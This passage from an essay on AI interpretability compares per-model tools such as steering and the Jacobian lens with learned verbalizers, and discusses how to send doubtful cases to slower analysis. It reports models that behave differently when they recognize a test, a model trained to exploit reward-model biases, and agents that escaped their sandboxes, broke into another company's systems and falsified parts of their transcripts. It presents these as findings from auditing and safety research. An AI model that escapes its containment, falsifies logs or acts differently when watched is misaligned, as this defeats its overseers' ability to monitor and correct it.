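Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining text. The agents with all the data apparently assumed that misbehavior came from later training and searched there, while the others searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA helped agents connect a habit to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. In a typical success, an agent without training data got the target to put chocolate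 in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that attributed this to known reward-model biases.

The NLA had an advantage that limits what the comparison shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text that did not mention the Oxford study, but they built the NLA, unlike the SAE, from a copy of the target, which had already been trained on the invented documents. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data, so the SAE's failure here is probably due in part to its training data.

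The NLA may also have recalled the study from its own weights instead of reading it from the target's activations. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two. For a developer auditing its own model, the answer could be useful in either case, and copying the model to make an interpreter is easy. The result shows that an interpreter made from one model can be reused on many of that model's activations, but it is not evidence that an interpreter can be shared across models.

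### What per-model tools have found

Steering, a very simple method, produced one of the most consequential per-model results on a frontier model. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) explains that the rate fell because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Subtracting a steering vector for test awareness partly removed this effect and raised the rate to about 8%. In a talk about the same case, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

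Work on individual features has also explained specific failures. In Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the questions had a harmful framing. Steering one feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%, which suggests the model still had the knowledge but was not using it.

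A finding from one model can also guide work on another. Anthropic researchers had found that Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet, and had located the layer where it does so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA at that layer and replaced Haiku's activation with one rebuilt from an edited description. This consistently changed the rhyme to "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because its NLA reads a layer where the plan has less influence.

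#### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that reads activations as lists of words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The older logit lens, which skips straight to the model's output layer, works poorly early in the network, where activations encode information differently. The *Jacobian lens* first translates the activation, using a matrix that estimates how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer:

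$$J_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial r_{\text{out}}^{(i)}}{\partial r_{\ell}^{(i)}}$$

Each of the N terms uses one prompt and two positions in it. The vector $r_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ at the first position, and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The researchers took these cases from 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the model's own output matrix $W_U$, which gives every word-piece in the vocabulary a score:

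$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

The averaging matters because an activation can have an effect specific to one prompt. Suppose a small step in some direction changes the score of "trick" by 2, 1 and 3 in three prompts, and the score of "garden" by 6, −4 and −2. From the first prompt alone, the direction seems to be mainly about gardens. On average, the step raises the score of "trick" by 2 and leaves the score of "garden" unchanged, so the lens associates the direction with "trick".

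The lens is amortized over activations, since one matrix per layer serves every later input. But it needs no labelled answers and generates no sentences, so it cannot produce a detailed but false explanation. On Sonnet 4.5, it showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading, identified a protein's function from its sequence, and recognized suspicious search results as a prompt injection. In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens output even when the model's text contained nothing similar. The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and removing the corresponding directions sometimes caused malicious behavior that the model had not otherwise shown.

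Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" for a model that catered to the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one that tended to write malicious code. The first result is relevant to the comparison of auditing agents, because the model they audited had a similar motive. That comparison preceded the publication of the lens by two months and did not include it, but the lens is a per-model tool that might have given the agents the same clue with far fewer resources.

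When the researchers removed all the directions that the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently, but its more complex internal reasoning was impaired. This supports the paper's comparison with a "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which many brain processes share a small set of conscious contents. Training can also target these directions. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved even without interruptions, and removing the new directions from its activations undid most of the improvement.

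The lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is largely unreadable in the first third of the network. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that it shows which variables a model is using but not how the model computes them. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on two small GPT-2 models, found that the new lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer of one model and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. Models that small may differ from Sonnet 4.5, but the result is a reason not to assume the method works on every model.

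The averaging may cause some of the trouble. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly discards the bad clusters. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably and still produces one matrix per layer.

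*Anthropic's J-Lens* estimates that using the lens to monitor a small set of words while a model generates text adds almost no computation. An NLA takes too much computation to run during generation. The lens still has to be fitted to each model, so Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* page offers separate lenses for specific models.

### Why two large teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, it announced that it now chose problems whose solutions were likely to make very advanced AI safer, and measured progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tests related to that goal. Its researchers would try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and design new ones only if those failed.

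The team's two broad reasons were that rapid progress in AI had brought new opportunities and challenges, and that the field's own record was mixed. It thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed likely to make a difference. One case it examined was SAEs, which it had worked on for much of 2024. It had judged them by how well they rebuilt activations from few features, but later found it hard to say what an improvement on that measure meant. Practical tests were more informative and often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team still considered near-complete reverse engineering "far out of reach", though it did not rule it out. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks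 the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Anthropic described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes much of the change to reasoning that no longer appears in text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring a model's activations becomes more urgent as reading its text becomes less reliable.

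Lindsey also cited a growing need for investigations after incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Interpretability has contributed little to some of them, including the investigation of a breach at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability", and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

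Henry attributes this partly to immature tools and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments. The successes with Opus 4.6 fit this assessment because they mostly concerned single transcripts in which researchers already knew something odd had happened.

Both teams were responding to rapid progress in AI. DeepMind's team also drew on the field's past successes and failures, while Anthropic gave more weight to incidents and to reasoning that models no longer write out. None of this shows that full understanding is impossible. Both teams chose methods that work on current problems, which so far include steering vectors, Jacobian lenses and NLAs. Neither team chose learned interpreters over per-model analysis as such.

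### The case for full understanding

Supporters of reverse engineering want guarantees that current tools can't give. According to the *Reverse engineering* page of Shallow Review, an overview of AI safety research, someone who knew a model's internal algorithm could predict its behavior in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. NLAs can't make this possible even when their descriptions are true because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede, they describe what an activation encodes at one point, not the algorithm that produced it. They also note that a model may be unable to put into words some information that mechanistic methods can detect, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

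*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability compete with methods that only look at a model's inputs and outputs and need less work, so researchers keep what performs best in that comparison instead of what increases understanding. On this view, NLAs fail because nobody can trace a description to a part of the activation and because the description may be made up. The second criticism is fair, but the auditing experiment shows that an unreliable tool can still lead an investigator to findings they can verify.

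A commenter on the DeepMind announcement objected more broadly that asking researchers to justify projects by their likely impact may prevent the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is partly about how much time is left, because open-ended science makes more sense if powerful AI systems are decades away than if they are already causing incidents.

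The strongest new evidence for the ambitious view is the finding by Goodfire and others in late 2026 that most neurons in large models seem to have one main function. These results have also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. DeepMind's team made its decision almost a year before the neuron results, but Anthropic's announcement came only days after two of its own researchers had published similar findings. Anthropic's team evidently did not consider readable neurons enough reason to return to its old agenda.

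Understanding a model's parts may not be enough to understand its computation, because a large model can use hundreds of thousands of neurons on a single token. AI agents can already describe neurons in bulk, and supporters can reasonably hope that agents will also work out how the neurons combine. A convincing demonstration would predict how a frontier model will behave in a situation nobody has tried, using only an understanding of its parts. The per-model successes described here instead explained or changed behavior that researchers could already observe, or exposed other behavior by intervening on the model.

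## How can the two approaches be combined?

In the audit of Opus 4.6, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested why the model had ignored a tool's result, and an attribution graph confirmed part of the explanation. Statisticians routinely divide the work this way. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) get a fast answer for every dataset from a trained network, test it, and use slower methods only where a test fails.

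### Sending doubtful cases to slower methods

Users first check the network on simulated data, with the rank test and by seeing whether it recovers known parameters. Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps:

1. The network produces 2,000 draws from its posterior. The user measures how far the dataset's summary lies from the average simulated summary, allowing for the usual spread (the Mahalanobis distance). If the dataset is no farther out than 95% of the simulated ones, the user accepts the draws.
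2. Otherwise, the user gives each draw θ a weight, w = p(x|θ)p(θ)/q(θ|x), which corrects for the network's having produced some values too often and others too rarely. A diagnostic called Pareto-k measures how far a few huge weights dominate the result. The user accepts the weighted draws if it is at most 0.7.
3. If that fails too, the user runs 2,048 short MCMC chains that start from the network's draws, and accepts the result if chains from different starting points agree.

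The instrument that reads 10, for which the exact posterior is N(5, 1/2), illustrates the second step. If the network returns N(4, 1/2), the weights are proportional to e^(2θ), so a draw at 5 counts 7.4 times as much as a draw at 4, and the weighted average is 5. If the network returns N(4, 0.001), nearly all its draws lie between 3.9 and 4.1, so no weighting can move their average to 5, and Pareto-k should exceed 0.7.

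| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at step 1 | Accepted at step 2 | Sent to MCMC | Total time | Estimated time with MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 95% | 4% | 0.6% | 5 min | 688 min |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 85% | 14% | 1.1% | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 90% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 659 min | 11,594 min |

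The share of datasets that needed MCMC depends on how unusual the data are. For the extreme values, Li and colleagues deliberately simulated the test data from a wider prior than the training data. For the yes-or-no outcomes they used the same prior, so the 4.8% of datasets that failed the first test were essentially false alarms, at the rate the threshold allows. MCMC did not converge on a few of the hardest datasets in the other three problems. Starting from the rejected draws still shortened the MCMC runs in two of the four problems, much as a search can start from a sparse autoencoder's code.

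The first test checks only the data, and the network gave poor answers for some datasets that passed it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend sending every dataset to the second step when accuracy matters. MCMC can correct the network's errors, but it can't correct the user's mistaken assumptions.

The second step also needs a formula for the likelihood, which nobody has for a language model's activations. Identifying an interpreter's doubtful answers therefore requires another method.

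### Predicting which explanations are wrong

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) uses a network to predict Shapley values quickly, then applies extra computation to the inputs where those predictions seem least reliable. It proposes two ways to identify these inputs. One is to train 20 copies of the network from different random starts and measure how much their scores disagree. The other is to train a separate network to predict the first network's error from the input. The user decides what share of inputs will keep the fast scores.

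They tested the signals on 4,000 examples from each of four datasets. The errors below are mean squared differences from scores computed with many more runs of the target model.

| Dataset | What the target model predicts | Error over all inputs | Error over the half judged most reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 0.014 | Under 0.003 |
| UCI-News | Whether an article gets over 1,400 shares | 0.032 | Under 0.025 |
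| Yelp | Whether a review is positive | 0.11 | Under 0.07 |
| Toxigen | Whether a text is toxic | 0.032 | Under 0.007 |

These gains come from selection alone. For the other inputs, Monteiro Paes and colleagues blend the fast scores with slower estimates from repeated runs of the target model:

$$\text{blend} = \lambda\cdot\text{fast} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{slow}$$

The weight on the fast scores, λ, is chosen on separate data for each level of predicted error. Blending can reduce error. For example, if the fast scores have an average squared error of 4, the slow scores have 6, and the two errors are unrelated, then the best λ is 0.6 and the blend's average squared error is 0.36 × 4 + 0.16 × 6 = 2.4, lower than either.

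On UCI-News and Toxigen, the slow estimates were less accurate than the fast ones because they used few runs of the target model. Replacing the fast estimates with the slow ones made the explanations worse, but blending the two still improved them. A fallback is useful only if it has enough resources to be more accurate than the answer it replaces, and the same is true of an AI agent with time for only a few experiments.

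Extra computation for a fifth of the inputs mainly improved the worst explanations. On Yelp, the worst 4% of explanations after this step ranked the words of a review more accurately than the worst 10% had before it. In one lukewarm pizza review that the target model classed as negative, the fast explainer missed "not amazing", but the blended explanation identified it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested only Shapley values for text and tabular classifiers. Free-text descriptions can't be averaged like scores, so a verbalizer's claims need separate tests.

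### A procedure for language models

For a verbalizer, the equivalent routine could work as follows:

1. *Propose.* Run the verbalizer on several tokens, pick a claim that recurs, and restate it as a prediction, such as "the model has already chosen its rhyme at the end of the first line".
2. *Remove the activation.* Give a language model the same text without activations, and ask it to explain the behavior. If it suggests the same hypothesis, the verbalizer's agreement adds little evidence.
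3. *Intervene.* Change the supposed cause by patching, steering or editing the prompt, and compare the effect with that of an irrelevant change of the same size.
4. *Escalate.* If the results conflict or the stakes are high, go on to full per-model analysis, such as an attribution graph or a search of the training data.

On long transcripts, an auditor can begin the first step by scanning wide windows, then read single tokens where something turns up. To make this possible, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA to describe the average of up to 256 neighboring activations. This works for signals that persist across many tokens. When Qwen3-8B had invented a record because a tool was broken, wider windows revealed the invention more often, until the window was longer than the invented passage. But wider windows made it harder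 to find a secret word that was mostly readable at one point in the transcript.

The second step depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's historical period. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Giving only the text to a copy of the target tests whether the activations contain something the target doesn't report when asked, while giving it to the strongest available model tests whether the auditor needed the verbalizer at all.

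The third step is necessary because verbalizers rarely identify causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that finds odd behaviors in ordinary conversations and tests explanations by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The agent traced the error to the function's parameter names, "max" and "min". When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

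They then tested whether interpretability tools help predict the results of such edits. Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the behavior. Giving it an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions for either of two target models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but they included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

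This is strong evidence against trusting a verbalizer's causal explanation without testing it, at least for behavior whose cause lies in the prompt. The evidence is weaker for explanations that involve hidden motives or a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which may have no clear counterpart in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the predictor intervene, because an intervention would have revealed or approximated the answer. Their result therefore applies to verbalizers used alone, not to the whole procedure.

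### The rhyme plan, step by step

The edited couplet in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA paper is a convenient example because they published most of the steps. When prompted for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit".

At the line break after "grab it", the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. This suggested the hypothesis that Opus had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line. The description also quoted a request to fix a poem, but the prompt contained no such request, so the researchers could not take the description literally.

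The hypothesis does not pass the control that removes the activation. A carrot and the words "grab it" make "rabbit" easy to guess, and it is not much harder to guess that the model plans ahead. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior to Opus without mentioning the cause, and Opus could guess the cause. It could also do this for the three other published cases they checked, including the unexpected replies in Russian. Opus may have known about the earlier rhyme experiment on Haiku 3.5, which would make this control too strict. Still, the NLA's description alone is weak evidence of a plan.

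*Intervene.* Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then made the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", which also turned "habit" into "house". They added the difference Δ between the reconstructor's two vectors to Opus's activation h at the line break only:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}})-AR(z_{\text{original}})$$

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared as an ending, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. About half the attempts failed, some with incoherent endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

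The change shows that the activation at the line break can influence a word several tokens later. To check that the vector does not promote "mouse" in every context, one could add it in a prompt unrelated to animals or rhymes.

When an intervention only partly works, more analysis is needed. Replacing the whole activation failed on Opus but worked on Haiku 3.5, where earlier per-model analysis had shown which layer to read. The two approaches can therefore be combined by first using per-model analysis to find where to apply a verbalizer.

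### What the fallback does to the cost

The basic break-even formula assumed that the interpreter replaces per-model analysis entirely. Suppose instead that a share r of cases still goes on to full analysis at cost p. With training cost C and a cost of *a* for each fast answer and its checks, n cases cost C + na + rnp, compared with np for full analysis of everything. Dividing by n shows that reuse pays when

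$$\frac{C}{n}+a<(1-r)\,p$$

For example, reinforcement learning for the Gemma NLA took 576 GPU-hours, so C = 576. With invented values of a = 10 GPU-hours, p = 100 GPU-hours and r = 0.3, the break-even point is 576/(70 − 10) = 9.6 cases, so the interpreter saves compute overall from the tenth case.

| Share sent to full analysis (r) | Cases needed before reuse pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
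| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 58 |
| 0.9 or more | Never |

The number of datasets needed to break even rises slowly at first and then very fast as r, the fraction that still need full analysis, increases, because the fast answer and its checks take time even when full analysis follows. In the statistical examples r was small. For the human decisions, training took 85 minutes, the first two steps took 48 minutes for all 15,000 datasets, and MCMC would have taken about 46 seconds per dataset. With r = 0.045, the workflow would have started saving time after 116 datasets.

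More accurate descriptions could lower r. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. This made the NLA's checkable claims substantially more accurate but made it less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

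For some questions, p is already too low to justify starting with a verbalizer. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' agent, with 5 to 15 prompt edits, costs about $1 to $2. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, having an NLA describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript costs $5. An auditor who suspects something in the prompt should usually edit the prompt first and save the verbalizer for states that no prompt edit can isolate.

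### When the errors look confident

The formula measures only how much work the scheme takes. If the diagnostic misses wrong answers, fewer cases go on to full analysis and the scheme looks more efficient. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In both columns, the diagnostic flags 15% of correct answers. It flags 90% of wrong answers for familiar targets, but only 20% for an unfamiliar target, whose errors look confident.

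| Per 100 cases | Familiar targets | Unfamiliar target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fast answers | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Correct answers flagged | 12 | 6 |
| Sent to full analysis | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 2 of 70 | 48 of 82 |
| Cases needed before reuse pays | 10 | 9 |

On the unfamiliar target, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong, yet the interpreter seems to break even sooner. Someone who tracked only resource use and the number of warnings would think the system had improved.

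This is likely when the target differs from the training models, because most diagnostics come from the same training as the interpreter. Twenty explainers trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer, and a network trained to predict errors on familiar inputs may not recognize new kinds of error. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's confidence measures have a similar weakness, since they need candidate answers or known secrets. Signals that work on fine-tuned test models may also fail on ordinary ones. A planted secret often appears as a concept out of place in the conversation, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found that the causes of natural behaviors are usually ordinary parts of the prompt.

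One precaution is to send a random sample of accepted answers to full analysis. This can quickly expose a general breakdown but will usually miss a rare dangerous error. In the unfamiliar case above, about 12 of 20 sampled answers would be wrong. But if only 1 accepted answer in 100 were wrong, a sample of 20 would include an error just 18% of the time.

Another precaution is to use a causal test that does not depend on the interpreter. The "mouse" vector came from the NLA's reconstructor, which can share the verbalizer's mistakes. Editing the prompt avoids this problem, as does patching in an activation that the target produced on another prompt.

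Both kinds of causal test require a hypothesis. If a verbalizer's output doesn't mention a hidden motive, the auditor has no claim to test and no warning to follow up. Auditors should therefore run some of the full analyses on transcripts for which the verbalizer's output contained nothing unusual.
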